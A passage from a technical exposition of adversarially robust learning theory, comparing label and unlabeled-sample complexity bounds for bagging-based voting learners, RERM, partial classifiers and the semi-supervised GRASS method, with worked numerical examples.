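| Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026 | d/ε | d/ε² | 2^n, or about VC* per vote with random sampling |

No learner can improve on d/ε and d/ε² labels in general, because the theorems cover every attacker, including one who cannot change anything. Learning against that attacker is ordinary learning, which already needs that many labels. Unlabeled examples or known test inputs can therefore no longer reduce the number of labels needed by the factor VC*.

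The new bounds also don't depend on how many perturbations the attacker can choose from. Montasser notes that an earlier result for perturbation sets with at most k members required about d log k/ε labels. If the attacker can give each pixel of an image any of 15 values, log k is proportional to the number of pixels, so the earlier bound grows with the image's resolution.

Both papers are preprints. Two independent proofs with different arguments support the realizable result, and the shorter one appears below. The agnostic rate without logarithms depends on Hanneke and Shaeiri's paper alone, which takes one lemma from another recent paper.

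### Why a vote among flawed classifiers is robust

Montasser's learner picks a random number t between n/4 and n − 1, draws t examples with replacement from the first t in the sample, and runs RERM on them. It repeats this on the order of VC* + log(1/δ) times and takes a majority vote.

Each of these classifiers may have a large robust error, as in the class with 100 flaws. But to defeat the majority vote, the attacker must find a single point z that misleads at least half of the classifiers. In that class, any z misleads only one. Montasser proves a similar general result, that for most inputs, no single perturbation misleads a large share of the classifiers that RERM returns on random samples.

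The proof first fixes a rule that replaces each input x with one particular point in U(x). Once the rule is fixed, the attack involves no further choice, and labeling the replaced inputs is an ordinary learning problem whose VC dimension is at most d. RERM makes no errors on the replaced training inputs, because in the realizable case it is correct on all their perturbations. Standard theory then bounds how many of the RERM classifiers get a typical replaced input wrong. This bound holds for every fixed rule, including the one that replaces each x with the point that misleads the largest share of classifiers. For a constant c, the result is

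P(some z in U(x) misleads at least a share s of the classifiers) ≤ c · d/(s²n).

Setting s to one half would give the rate for a vote over all possible training samples. The learner has only one sample, so the rest of the proof shows that resampling from it works nearly as well.

### How many times the learner must call RERM

Montasser also shows that the number of calls can't be much smaller in general. The learner can access the class only by submitting labeled data to RERM and getting back a classifier. For every d and every sample size, he constructs classes with VC dimension d and VC* = 2^(d+1) − 1. On these classes, any learner that makes fewer than VC* calls can have robust error above 20 percent with probability at least 1/3 on some robustly realizable distribution. For d = 10, 2,046 calls may not be enough, however many labeled examples the learner has.

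To see why, split the classifiers that RERM has returned into two halves. Montasser's classes are rich enough that two points u and v exist with the following labels:

| Classifiers | Label of u | Label of v |
|---|---|---|
| First half of those returned | 0 | 0 |
| Second half of those returned | 1 | 1 |
| All others in the class | 1 | 0 |

The correct classifier is probably among the others, because the class is so large that many of its members fit the sample. The correct classifier gives u and v different labels, but every classifier the learner has received gives them the same label. The learner therefore can't tell which point gets which label, however it combines the returned classifiers. Such points exist as long as each half has at most 2^d − 1 members, so the argument covers up to VC* − 1 calls.

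In ordinary learning, three calls to a routine that minimizes standard error, followed by a majority vote, give the optimal rate in the realizable case. Robustness therefore requires more computation on some classes, though not more labels. For linear classifiers, where VC* is about as large as d, the number of calls is moderate, and they can all run in parallel.

### Binomial bagging and its counting proof

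Hanneke and Shaeiri resample differently, using a method they call binomial bagging. It keeps each training example independently with probability 1/2 and runs RERM on the examples kept. The exact version runs RERM on each of the 2^n subsets of the sample and takes a majority vote over the resulting classifiers. The main part of the proof for the realizable case uses only counting.

For each example (x, y) in the sample, build the vote from the other n − 1 examples and check whether it makes a robust error on x. Let q be the number of errors. For each error, choose one point z in U(x) that the vote mislabels, and call it the witness. The rest of the argument involves only these q witnesses, so it does not depend on the size of the perturbation sets.

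For each of the q examples, half of the 2^n subsets of the full sample leave that example out. The vote that failed was over the classifiers from exactly these subsets, so at least half of those classifiers mislabel the witness. The other subsets contain the example, so their classifiers label every point in U(x) correctly, including the witness. Therefore at least a quarter of all the classifiers mislabel the witness, and all of these come from subsets without the example.

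Now suppose that d = 1 and q = 100.

- On average, a classifier mislabels at least 25 of the 100 witnesses. Since none can mislabel more than 100, at least 1 in 16 classifiers must mislabel 20 or more.
- Sauer's lemma limits the number of ways in which a class of VC dimension d can label q points. For d = 1 the limit is q + 1, so at most 101 patterns of errors are possible. Some pattern with at least 20 errors must therefore come from at least 1 in 16 × 101 = 1,616 subsets.
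- Every subset that produces this pattern leaves out the same 20 or more examples. But only 1 in 2^20 subsets, or about one in a million, leaves out 20 given examples.

The last two points contradict each other, so q can't be 100. For general d, if q is at least d, the same comparison gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16 · (eq/d)^d,

where e is about 2.718. The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only as a power of q. The inequality fails once q exceeds 60d, so the procedure makes at most 60d errors on any robustly realizable sample.

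Because a new test example has the same distribution as a removed training example, the expected robust error of a vote trained on n − 1 examples is at most 60d/n. With d = 10, about 60,000 labels guarantee an expected robust error of at most 1 percent. For a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri build a separate vote from each of many initial stretches of the sample and take the majority of these votes. This adds a term of order log(1/δ)/n to the error bound.

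Going through all 2^n subsets is impossible in practice, but on the order of VC* + log(n/δ) random subsets are enough to approximate each vote. Montasser's version needs fewer calls in total because it spreads one set of calls over all the initial segments.

Hanneke and Shaeiri use a variant of the counting argument to prove that a proper robust learner can succeed when the class has a finite projection number k. The learner then needs at most on the order of (kd log k + log(1/δ))/ε labels. The projection number is the smallest k such that, for any collection of classifiers from the class, some member of the class agrees with their majority vote wherever fewer than 1/k of them disagree with it. For thresholds on a line k is 2, because the middle threshold is itself the majority vote. The class on which every proper learner fails must therefore have an infinite projection number.

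### When no classifier is perfectly robust

In the agnostic case, RERM may make robust errors on its own training examples, so the counting argument no longer applies. A simple majority vote is also not enough, because it can have twice the robust error of the best classifier in the class. Suppose the best classifier has robust error η and the voters' average robust error is at most η. If half of the voters are wrong on each input in a fraction 2η of the inputs, the majority vote can fail on all of those inputs.

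Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore keep the share of voters that answer 1 and learn the cutoff it must reach for the final classifier to answer 1. They build the shares from the first two thirds of the sample and choose the cutoff that makes the fewest robust errors on the rest. If a share s of the voters is wrong on the worst perturbation of an input, a cutoff chosen at random between 0 and 1 fails on that input with probability s. The best cutoff does at least as well as a random one, so this step avoids the factor of 2.

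The remaining step is to bound the average share of wrong voters. For each removed example, the proof compares classifiers trained with that example to classifiers trained without it. The errors of the first group are easy to bound, because RERM does at least as well on its own subset as the best classifier for the whole sample does there. The two groups differ only through the coin flips that formed the subsets, and a class of VC dimension d can match random coin flips only to a limited extent.

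With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting classifier has robust error at most

η + C · (√(η(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n),

where C is a constant that does not depend on the class, the attacker or the distribution. Researchers call this a first-order bound because the excess over η shrinks when η itself is small. To illustrate, set C = 1 and let (d + log(1/δ))/n be 0.0001. The excess is 0.0051 for η = 0.25, 0.0011 for η = 0.01, and 0.0001 for η = 0. The formula thus covers the realizable rate of d/ε and the agnostic rate of d/ε² together, and it matches the best possible bound for ordinary learning up to the constant. Montasser instead converts his realizable learner into an agnostic one by boosting, which adds a factor of log n to the excess error and doesn't give the improvement for small η.

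### Why robustness can still cost more on a given distribution

These theorems are compatible with the Gaussian model, where robust accuracy provably takes more labels than standard accuracy, because a worst-case rate describes only the hardest distribution for each goal. Standard and robust learning have the same worst-case rate up to a constant, but a particular distribution can still be easy for one and hard for the other.

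Robust learning can require many more labeled examples than standard learning. In one example, the inputs come in d pairs, and every classifier in the class labels the first member of each pair 1 and the second 0. The attacker can move either member to a point that the two share, and the class contains a classifier for every labeling of the d shared points. Only one member of each pair occurs in the data. Standard learning needs no labels, because every classifier is correct on every unperturbed input. A robust learner must also give each shared point the label of the member that occurs, and it can't know which one that is until it has seen an example from the pair. If most pairs are rare, as in the coin-flip construction for ordinary learning, this takes on the order of d/ε labeled examples. The new upper bound rules out a larger gap.

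Montasser and colleagues (2019) turned this kind of ambiguity into a general lower bound. They consider pairs of inputs, one input for each label, whose perturbation sets share a point. Their robust shattering dimension, RS_U, is the largest number of such pairs for which, however the shared points are labeled, some classifier in the class gives each point's label to the whole perturbation set of the corresponding input. Every supervised robust learner needs at least on the order of RS_U/ε labels in the realizable case. Montasser and colleagues also use infinitely many pairs to show that robust learning can be impossible even if VC_U is zero, meaning that the class cannot give both labels to even one whole perturbation set.

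A powerful attacker can also make learning easier. Suppose the class contains all possible classifiers, so its VC dimension is infinite on an infinite domain, and the attacker can turn any input into any other. The only useful classifiers are then the two that give every input the same label, and one labeled example is enough to choose between them in the realizable case. *Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022) proves that a dimension that depends on both the class and the attacker determines which classes are robustly learnable. The 2026 bagging proof implies that this dimension is at most order d, as the 2022 paper conjectured. The optimal number of labels for a given class and attacker is still unknown.

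In the Gaussian example with a million coordinates, the worst-case rate for an error of 0.1 percent is on the order of a billion labels, ignoring constants. This rate applies because the best robust error in the example is far below one in a trillion, which makes the first-order bound practically the same as the realizable one. Averaging needs only about 10 labels for standard accuracy and 330 for robust accuracy, so the favorable distribution reduces the number of labels needed for both, but more so for standard accuracy.

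Voting can't close this gap, because the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues holds for every learner, proper or improper. The paired inputs and the Gaussian clouds are both hard for a robust learner because it doesn't know enough about where the inputs lie. Unlabeled examples can supply that information, so they may greatly reduce the number of labels needed for a particular class and attacker, even though the worst-case rates for standard and robust learning are the same.

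## Robust learning with few labels and many unlabeled examples

An unlabeled example shows the learner which inputs an attacker could substitute for it. If a classifier gives two of these inputs different labels, it makes a robust error whatever the true label is, so the learner can rule out that classifier without any labels. Attias and colleagues worked out how many labels this saves when the guarantee must hold for every distribution. Their strongest results are for the realizable case.

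Dughmi and Pour note in *Relatively Smart* that even in ordinary learning, unlabeled data can improve the worst-case rate if we assume the correct classifier is compatible in some way with the input distribution. Robust realizability is one such assumption. It requires a correct classifier that is also constant on the perturbation set of every input that occurs.

### Shattering whole perturbation sets

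The VC dimension counts single points, but a robust classifier has to give every member of U(x) the same label, so VC_U counts perturbation sets instead. It is the largest k for which there are inputs x₁, …, x_k such that, for every choice of labels y₁, …, y_k, some classifier in the class gives, for every i, the label yᵢ to every member of U(xᵢ). If the attacker can't change anything, VC_U equals the VC dimension. Against stronger attackers it can be smaller but never larger, because U(x) contains x.

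The class of flawed classifiers in the previous section, on which every proper learner fails, has VC dimension 1 but a VC_U of 0. All its classifiers label the unperturbed inputs 1, so none labels a whole perturbation set 0. In general, if VC_U is 0, no perturbation set can be labeled entirely 0 by one classifier in the class and entirely 1 by another. In the realizable case, the class then determines the label of every input that can occur, so the learner needs no labels.

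The lower bound for supervised learners depends on the robust shattering dimension RS_U, which counts pairs of inputs, one for each label, whose perturbation sets share a point. The two inputs in a pair may be identical, so RS_U is at least VC_U. The hypotheses give the shared points every combination of labels, so RS_U is at most the VC dimension.

### If the learner knows which inputs can occur

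Suppose the learner knows which inputs can occur (the support of the distribution) but not how often each one does. It can then discard every classifier whose prediction changes within U(x) for some x in the support. This never discards a classifier with zero robust error.

For the survivors, standard and robust error are the same, because a survivor that is right on x is right on all of U(x). Robust learning has turned into ordinary learning with a smaller class. If the survivors shatter some inputs in the support, they also give every combination of labels to the whole perturbation sets of those inputs. The VC dimension of the smaller class on the support is therefore at most VC_U, and ordinary learning theory gives a requirement on the order of

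(VC_U + log(1/δ))/ε

labels. A vote among survivors is constant on the same perturbation sets, so the learner can use the improper methods that reach this rate without extra logarithms.

If VC_U is at least 1, no learner can do better in the worst case. The proof uses the coin-flip construction from ordinary learning, applied to inputs for which the class can give each perturbation set a single label, in every combination across the sets.

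### A thousand touching pairs

Paired inputs like those in the previous section separate the contribution of labels from that of unlabeled inputs. Montasser and colleagues built such pairs from balls that touch at a single point, and Attias and colleagues reuse their construction. On a line, the balls are intervals. If the attacker can move any input by up to 1, inputs at 0 and 2 have perturbation sets that run from −1 to 1 and from 1 to 3, so they share only the point 1. Our example has 1,000 such pairs, placed far enough apart not to interfere with each other.

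As before, the class contains every labeling of the shared points. The other points in each left interval always have the label 1, and those in each right interval always have the label 0. A left interval is therefore constant only if its shared point has the label 1, and a right interval only if its shared point has the label 0. No interval can be all 1 under one classifier and all 0 under another, so VC_U is 0, while RS_U and the VC dimension are both 1,000.

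Now suppose that a coin flip decides which input of each pair occurs in the data, and that all pairs are equally likely. One unlabeled example settles the label of the shared point in its pair. Knowing the example's own label would add nothing, because it depends only on which side the input is on. For a pair that it hasn't seen, it can only guess, and half of its guesses are wrong. After m examples, its expected robust error is

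½ · (1 − 1/1,000)^m.

This is 18 percent after 1,000 examples, 5 percent after about 2,300 and 1 percent after about 3,900. A supervised learner needs just as many examples, and their labels don't help it.

The version of this construction in the appendix to Attias and colleagues' paper seems to contain a sign error. Both of its patterns for each pair give the shared point the label 1. Neither ball could then have the other label throughout, so the pair would not satisfy the definition of RS_U, which is the same in both papers. In the second pattern, the whole second ball needs the opposite label, as in the version above.

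### Marking failures instead of discarding classifiers

With a finite number of unlabeled examples, the learner doesn't know the whole support of the data distribution. A classifier that is constant on every perturbation set seen so far may not be constant on many others. Attias and colleagues address this with partial classifiers, which may leave some inputs without a label.

Each classifier h defines a partial classifier h⋆. If h is constant on U(x), then h⋆(x) = h(x). Otherwise h⋆(x) is a star, which counts as an error whatever the true label is. For example, if the intervals around 0 and 2 share a point, and h is 1 on all of the first interval but only part of the second, then h⋆(0) = 1 and h⋆(2) is a star. The standard error of h⋆ equals the robust error of h, because both count the inputs x for which h is wrong at x or not constant on U(x).

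A class of partial classifiers shatters a set of inputs if it can produce every combination of 0s and 1s on them without using stars, so the VC dimension of the new class is VC_U. Noga Alon and others proved that a finite VC dimension is also enough for learning partial classes. However, the usual method of picking any classifier that fits the sample can fail, because the chosen partial classifier may have stars almost everywhere else. In the example with 1,000 pairs, the learner could pick one with stars on nearly all the inputs it hasn't seen.

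The method that works, the one-inclusion graph, labels each new input x without choosing a member of the class. It lists all the star-free labelings that the class gives to the training inputs and x together. Two labelings are neighbors if they differ on exactly one input. The method draws an arrow between each pair of neighbors, choosing the directions so that at most VC_U arrows leave any labeling, which is always possible. If only one labeling matches the training labels, the method uses its label for x. Otherwise two neighbors match, and the method uses the label from the one the arrow points to.

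Suppose there are three inputs and the star-free labelings are 111, 011, 001 and 000, as for thresholds on a line. All the arrows can point towards 000, so at most one arrow leaves each labeling. Let 011 be the correct labeling.

| New input | Labelings that fit the other two labels | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 111 and 011 | 0 | Correct |
| Second | 011 and 001 | 0 | Wrong |
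| Third | 011 | 1 | Correct |

The prediction is wrong only if an arrow leaves the correct labeling along the new input. This can happen for at most VC_U of the m inputs. Since each input is equally likely to be the new one, the expected standard error is at most VC_U/m. Stars on inputs outside the list do not affect this bound.

To get a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, Attias and colleagues boost classifiers produced in this way into a majority vote. The number of labels this takes is on the order of

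(VC_U/ε) · log²(VC_U/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε.

An alternative bound for partial classes is VC_U · log(1/δ)/ε, which is often smaller at ordinary confidence levels.

### Standard accuracy from the existence of a robust classifier

If some classifier in the class has zero robust error, this method achieves standard error ε with on the order of VC_U/ε labels, up to logarithmic factors, and no unlabeled examples, even if the VC dimension is infinite. This doesn't contradict the lower bound for ordinary learning, because the class may have no classifier with zero robust error on the hard distributions used to prove that bound.

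Suppose the perturbation sets of 1,000 inputs all share one point, and the class contains every possible classifier. In ordinary learning theory, any of the 2^1,000 labelings is possible. But a robust classifier must give each input the same label as the shared point, so one labeled example reveals the label of all 1,000. The VC_U of this class is 1.

RERM can miss this. Given 500 labeled examples, it may return a classifier that is robustly correct on those and labels the remaining inputs at random. At least half of the inputs are unseen, so the classifier's standard error is at least 25 percent on average if all inputs are equally likely. Attias and colleagues extend this to every proper learner. For any sample size, there is a class with VC_U equal to 1 on which a given proper learner's standard error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7 on some robustly realizable distribution. Proper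 learners can also fail under attack for lack of robustness, but these errors occur even on unperturbed inputs.

### From standard accuracy to robustness

A classifier with small standard error can still have a large robust error. In the example with 1,000 pairs, it can label every input in the data correctly and every shared point incorrectly. GRASS, the generic adversarially robust semi-supervised learner of Attias and colleagues, uses unlabeled examples to repair this. It has four steps:

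1. Convert the class into partial classifiers.
2. Use the labeled examples to learn a classifier h₁ with standard error at most ε/3.
3. Give each unlabeled example the label that h₁ predicts for it. If h₁ leaves an input unlabeled, choose either label.
4. Run a supervised robust learner for the agnostic case on these pseudo-labeled examples, and return its classifier h₂.

The last step minimizes robust error, so the learner looks for a classifier that agrees with the pseudo-labels on whole perturbation sets. Minimizing standard error there would only lead back to h₁. The two-stage design resembles robust self-training and follows earlier work by Ruth Urner and others on ordinary learning, where a first classifier labels data for a second learner.

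The proof divides ε into three equal parts. With ε = 3 percent, the argument is as follows.

- The classifier h₁ gives at most 1 percent of inputs the wrong pseudo-label.
- Some classifier in the class has zero robust error on the true labels. On the pseudo-labels, it can fail only where h₁ was wrong, so its robust error is at most 1 percent. The supervised learner comes within another 1 percent of the best in the class, so h₂ has a robust error of at most 2 percent on the pseudo-labels.
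- Replacing the pseudo-labels by the true labels changes at most 1 percent of the labels. The robust error of h₂ is therefore at most 3 percent.

Each of the two learning steps may fail with probability δ/2, so the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

The supervised learner in step 4 has to be agnostic because the wrong pseudo-labels may leave no classifier with zero robust error. Agnostic learning normally takes on the order of 1/ε² examples. Here, however, the best robust error in the class is at most ε/3, and Attias and colleagues use a sharper bound for such nearly realizable data. With the 2019 learner of Montasser and colleagues in step 4, the number of unlabeled examples is on the order of

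(VC · VC* + log(1/δ))/ε,

up to logarithmic factors. Only the labeled sample depends on VC_U.

When VC_U is at least 1, the learner needs on the order of VC_U/ε labels even if it knows the distribution of inputs exactly, so GRASS uses close to the smallest possible number of labels. Unlabeled examples can replace labels, but the total number of examples, labeled and unlabeled together, must still be at least on the order of RS_U/ε. Otherwise, a supervised learner with the same total could ignore some of its labels, run the semi-supervised method and beat the supervised lower bound. For the 1,000 pairs, RS_U equals the VC dimension, so the total has to grow with the number of pairs.

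### When the output has to belong to the class

GRASS uses improper learners in both stages. Attias and colleagues use the class of flawed classifiers from the previous section to prove that no choice of proper learners would work in general. All the inputs there have the true label 1, so the learner learns no more from a labeled example than from an unlabeled one. The supervised proof therefore applies to the total number of examples. However many labeled and unlabeled examples a proper learner has, there is a class and distribution on which its robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

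Their theorem as printed gives the class VC dimension 0, which can't be right, because a class of VC dimension 0 contains only one classifier and a proper learner would return it. Their proof and the original theorem of Montasser and colleagues give a VC dimension of at most 1.

A learner that knows the support exactly can be proper, because it can discard every classifier that is non-constant over U(x) for some x in the support. A finite unlabeled sample may not be enough for this if the classifiers can be non-constant on too many different combinations of inputs. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, had already measured this variety by the VC dimension of the margin class. The margin area of a classifier is the set of inputs x for which it is non-constant over U(x), and the margin class is the collection of all the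 classifiers' margin areas.

In the example with 300 inputs and 100 flaws per classifier, the margin areas include every set of 100 inputs, so the margin class has VC dimension 100 although the original class has VC dimension 1. Combining constructions of all sizes makes the margin class's VC dimension infinite. Ashtiani and colleagues expect it to be finite for most natural classes and attacks. For example, with linear classifiers and an attacker who can move inputs a fixed distance, each margin area is the strip around the decision boundary, and the margin class has finite VC dimension.

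If the problem is robustly realizable and the margin class has finite VC dimension d, the method keeps the classifiers that make no errors on the labeled examples, then returns any of these whose margin area contains none of the unlabeled examples. At least one always exists, because the perfectly robust classifier passes both tests. Up to logarithmic factors, VC/ε labels are enough for every classifier that passes the first test to have a standard error of at most ε, and d/ε unlabeled examples are enough for every classifier that passes the second to have a margin area of probability at most ε. The robust error of the returned classifier is at most the sum of these two bounds, 2ε.

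Without unlabeled data, a proper learner that minimizes robust error would also need labeled examples to cover the margin class. The method of Ashtiani and colleagues uses unlabeled examples for this instead. They also prove a version for margin classes of infinite VC dimension, but it assumes that the learner can query the exact probability of any classifier's margin area, which no finite sample can provide in general.

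This learner depends on a single classifier being both accurate and stable. Ashtiani and colleagues construct an eight-point example in which one classifier has zero standard error and another has a margin area of probability zero. Two distributions give every classifier in the class the same standard error and the same margin probability, but the most robust classifier differs between them. Robust error depends on how much a classifier's errors overlap with its margin area, and measuring that overlap requires labels.

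### How the 2026 bound changes the comparison

In 2022, GRASS could achieve most of its label saving without partial classifiers. If step 2 learns the original class by ordinary methods, it needs on the order of VC/ε labels, and the rest of the proof stays the same. Attias and colleagues pointed out that this alone was an exponential improvement, since the best supervised bound was then VC · VC*/ε. Supervised bagging now reaches VC/ε without unlabeled data, so this simpler version of GRASS no longer saves any labels in the worst case. The remaining guaranteed saving comes from replacing VC with VC_U.

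The same advance reduces the need for unlabeled examples. Attias and colleagues designed GRASS so that any better supervised learner could replace the one in step 4. The calculation below uses Hanneke and Shaeiri's first-order bound for that step. It is a derivation, not a theorem quoted from either paper.

Let m be the number of unlabeled examples and K = VC + log(2/δ). The best robust error on the pseudo-labels is at most ε/3. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, the new learner exceeds it by at most

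C · (√((ε/3) · K/m) + K/m),

where C is the constant in their theorem, taken to be at least 1. Setting m = 12C²K/ε makes the first term ε/6 and the second at most ε/12. The excess is at most ε/4, which is within the ε/3 that GRASS allows. The number of unlabeled examples therefore only has to be on the order of

(VC + log(1/δ))/ε.

For a class with VC = 10 and VC* = 2,047, this removes a factor of about 2,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The first-order form of the bound is essential. Montasser's agnostic bound lacks it, so using that bound directly would require on the order of VC/ε² unlabeled examples, times logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.01, that is at least 100 times as many.

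The table compares the resulting guarantees in the realizable case, leaving out logarithmic factors and terms that depend on δ.

| Method | Labeled examples | Unlabeled examples | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashtiani and colleagues, 2020 | VC/ε | VC of the margin class/ε | A member of the class |
| GRASS, 2022 | VC_U/ε | VC · VC*/ε | A vote |
| Bagging, 2026 | VC/ε | None | A vote |
| GRASS with the 2026 first-order bound (derived) | VC_U/ε | VC/ε | A vote |

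The method of Ashtiani and colleagues now needs about as many labels as bagging, plus unlabeled examples. Its remaining advantage is that it returns a single classifier from the class. The updated GRASS needs about as many examples in total as bagging, but the number that need labels is only proportional to VC_U.

### When VC_U is much smaller than VC

Linear classifiers show when this difference is large. Suppose the inputs have D coordinates and lie within distance 1 of the origin, and the attacker can move each input a Euclidean distance of up to γ. A linear classifier is constant on U(x) only if x is at least γ away from its decision boundary. Robust realizability therefore means that some boundary separates the two labels with a margin of γ on each side.

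In this case, VC_U is about 1/γ² when 1/γ² is well below D, the number of input coordinates, whereas the VC dimension is D + 1. With D = 10,000 and γ = 0.1, VC_U is about 100, roughly a hundredth of the VC dimension. With γ = 0.01, 1/γ² is also 10,000 and the advantage disappears. The number of labels needed falls substantially only if the attack size γ is large compared with 1/√D.

The logarithms also matter at this scale. With VC_U = 100 and ε = 0.01, the factor log²(VC_U/ε) in the label bound is about 85, which cancels nearly all of the hundredfold saving. The alternative bound is better here because its factor log(1/δ) is about 4 when δ = 0.05 and half of δ is allotted to the first stage.

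Proving that unlabeled data saves labels requires a large RS_U as well as a gap between VC_U and VC, because the supervised lower bound depends on RS_U. The gap alone is not enough, since supervised learners sometimes need far fewer than VC/ε labels, as they do when the attacker can turn any input into any other.

A short calculation shows that RS_U is at least D − 1 for linear classifiers. The construction uses one coordinate direction as "up" and one point on each of the other D − 1 axes, with all the points at the same small distance from the origin. Each point has an input with label 1 at distance γ above it and an input with label 0 at distance γ below it. The perturbation sets of these two inputs touch at the point.

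A flat boundary through the origin has all the upper inputs on one side and all the lower inputs on the other, each at distance exactly γ. Tilting the boundary by a small angle θ in a suitable direction puts the chosen points on any combination of sides. The tilt moves the boundary away from the inputs that need more room by an amount proportional to θ. It also brings the boundary closer to them by γ(1 − cos θ), which is proportional to θ² and therefore smaller when θ is small enough. Every combination of labels for the D − 1 points is thus possible with a margin of at least γ.

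This is the example of the touching pairs within an ordinary class of classifiers. A learner that knows which direction is up can label every input. It still has to find out which input of each pair occurs, and unlabeled examples are as useful for this as labeled ones. A supervised learner needs on the order of D/ε labels in the worst case, while GRASS needs on the order of 1/(γ²ε), up to logarithmic factors. The argument depends on the attack covering the whole gap between the two layers of inputs. If the layers were further apart, the perturbation sets in a pair would not touch, and the learner would not need to know which input occurs.

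The number of unlabeled examples GRASS needs still grows in proportion to D. For linear classifiers, the dual VC dimension is about the same as the VC dimension, so the 2022 bound is on the order of D²/ε and the derived bound is on the order of D/ε. With D = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, these are ten billion and one million examples, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The lower bound on the total number of examples is also on the order of D/ε, so when labels are few, the derived bound for this class can't be reduced by more than a constant factor.

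## Few labels when no classifier is perfectly robust

In the realizable case, unlabeled examples reduce the number of labels needed because the learner can discard every classifier whose prediction changes within the perturbation set of an input that occurs. But if the lowest robust error η is 2 percent, even the best classifier's prediction may change within the perturbation sets of 2 percent of the inputs, so the learner may discard that classifier too.

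Suppose both inputs of a touching pair occur in the data. Every classifier in that class is non-constant on one of the two intervals, so it cannot be robust at both inputs. The input at which it should be robust depends on how often each input occurs and how often each has the label that the class can give it. Unlabeled examples show only how often each input occurs.

### How η comes to count three times

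GRASS can run unchanged in the agnostic case. Attias and colleagues prove that its robust error is then at most 3η + ε, whereas full agnostic learning requires a bound of η + ε. With η = 2 percent and ε = 1 percent, these bounds are 7 percent and 3 percent.

- The best partial classifier has a standard error of 2 percent, because stars count as errors. The first stage comes within ε/3 of it, so h₁ gives at most 2.33 percent of inputs the wrong pseudo-label.
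- The most robust classifier in the class can fail on the pseudo-labels only where it fails on the true labels or where h₁ is wrong. Its robust error on the pseudo-labels is at most 2 + 2.33 = 4.33 percent.
- The supervised robust learner comes within another ε/3 of that, so h₂ has a robust error of at most 4.67 percent on the pseudo-labels.
- Going back to the true labels changes at most 2.33 percent of them, so the robust error of h₂ is at most 7 percent.

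Full agnostic learning would guarantee 3 percent.

The guarantees of the two stages alone can't give a better bound. Ignoring ε, suppose h₁ is wrong on 2 percent of the inputs and the best classifier fails on a different 2 percent. The best classifier then has a robust error of 4 percent on the pseudo-labels. Another classifier might repeat all of h₁'s mistakes and fail on a further 4 percent of the inputs. Its robust error on the pseudo-labels is also 4 percent, so the second stage could return it instead of the best classifier, although its true robust error is 6 percent.

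The same steps give a more informative bound. If h₁ has standard error e, then h₂ has a robust error of at most

η + 2e + ε/3.

The factor of 3 appears only because the general guarantee for e is no better than η + ε/3. In practice e may be much smaller. In the threshold example from the first section, η is 10 percent although a perfect threshold exists for unperturbed inputs. If h₁ is close to that threshold, the guarantee is close to 10 percent instead of 30 percent. A learner can estimate e to within ε using on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² held-out labeled examples, however rich the class is.

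### The number of examples

To learn partial classifiers in the agnostic case, the first stage finds the largest part of the labeled sample that some partial classifier fits without errors or stars. It then boosts one-inclusion predictors on that part until their vote fits all of it. The vote makes no more errors on the full sample than the best partial classifier does, and it depends on few enough examples for this to carry over to new inputs. The number of labels is on the order of

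(VC_U/ε²) · log²(VC_U/ε²) + log(1/δ)/ε².

As in the realizable case, the logarithmic factor can cancel the saving in labels. For the linear classifiers with VC = 10,000 and VC_U = 100, the squared logarithm at ε = 1 percent is about 190, so the guarantee for GRASS is no better than the one for bagging. Attias and colleagues give no agnostic bound without this factor, so a provable saving requires a larger gap between VC_U and VC.

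For the second stage, they use the 2019 supervised learner, which requires on the order of VC · VC*/ε² unlabeled examples, up to logarithmic factors. The first-order bound of Hanneke and Shaeiri improves this too. The best robust error on the pseudo-labels is at most 2η + ε/3, and solving their bound for an excess of ε/3 gives a requirement on the order of

(VC + log(1/δ)) · (η + ε)/ε²

unlabeled examples. This is again a derivation, not a published theorem. With η = 2 percent and ε = 1 percent, it amounts to about 300 examples per unit of VC dimension, ignoring constants.

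### Why η + ε takes more labels

Attias and colleagues also prove that a learner needs at least on the order of RS_U/ε² labels to reach the full guarantee of η + ε, even if it knows the distribution of inputs exactly.

The proof sketch uses RS_U touching pairs of inputs, one labeled 1 and the other 0. A coin flip decides which input in each pair is slightly more frequent, with a share (1 + α)/2 of the pair's probability. The best classifier gives the shared point the label of the more frequent input and so errs on the other under attack, which makes η equal to (1 − α)/2.

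To match this, the learner has to find the more frequent input in most pairs. For a single pair, this is like finding out which way a coin is biased, which takes on the order of 1/α² examples. With α = 4 percent, that is roughly 600 examples per pair. Choosing wrongly in a quarter of the pairs adds one percentage point to the error. Setting α proportional to ε gives the rate RS_U/ε².

This argument is sound for supervised learners, but it doesn't support the claim about known input distributions. In these examples, a learner given the input distribution can determine the answer from the frequencies of the inputs. Proving the claim would require hard examples that differ only in their labels.

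### A lower bound on the factor

The other negative result is that about as many labels as GRASS uses are not enough, in general, to guarantee any factor below 3/2 on η. The proof shows that this is what Attias and colleagues mean. The theorem is printed as a weaker claim, that for every γ > 0 there is a class on which a guarantee of (3/2 − γ)η + ε takes at least on the order of VC_U/ε² labels. That claim is weak because the class in the proof has a VC_U of 0.

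The proof uses the touching pairs again, now with the best possible robust error on each pair equal to 1/2. On a pair without a labeled example, the learner must guess, and its expected error is 3/4. As the number of pairs grows while the number of labels stays fixed, nearly all pairs lack a labeled example, so the ratio of the learner's expected error to the best possible error approaches 3/2.

The sketch doesn't specify the labels, but these numbers fit if both inputs of a pair are equally likely and share a label chosen by a coin flip. A classifier in the class can then be right on at most one interval. Its error on the pair is 1/2 if it labels the shared point correctly and 1 otherwise, so guessing gives an expected error of 3/4.

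An improper learner can do better because it can give both intervals the same label throughout. Its guesses are then either all correct or all wrong, so its average error is 1/2, no worse than that of the best classifier in the class. More generally, the better of the two constant classifiers never has a robust error above 1/2. The argument therefore covers learners that choose among the patterns in the class, but not GRASS, which is improper.

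A modified example, which is not in the paper, gives a smaller factor that holds for every learner. In each pair, the left input has 70 percent of the probability and the right input has 30 percent. The right input is always labeled 0. The left input is labeled 1 in a random 5/7 of the pairs and 0 in the rest. The learner may know all of this except which pairs have a left input labeled 1. The table shows the lowest possible robust error within a pair.

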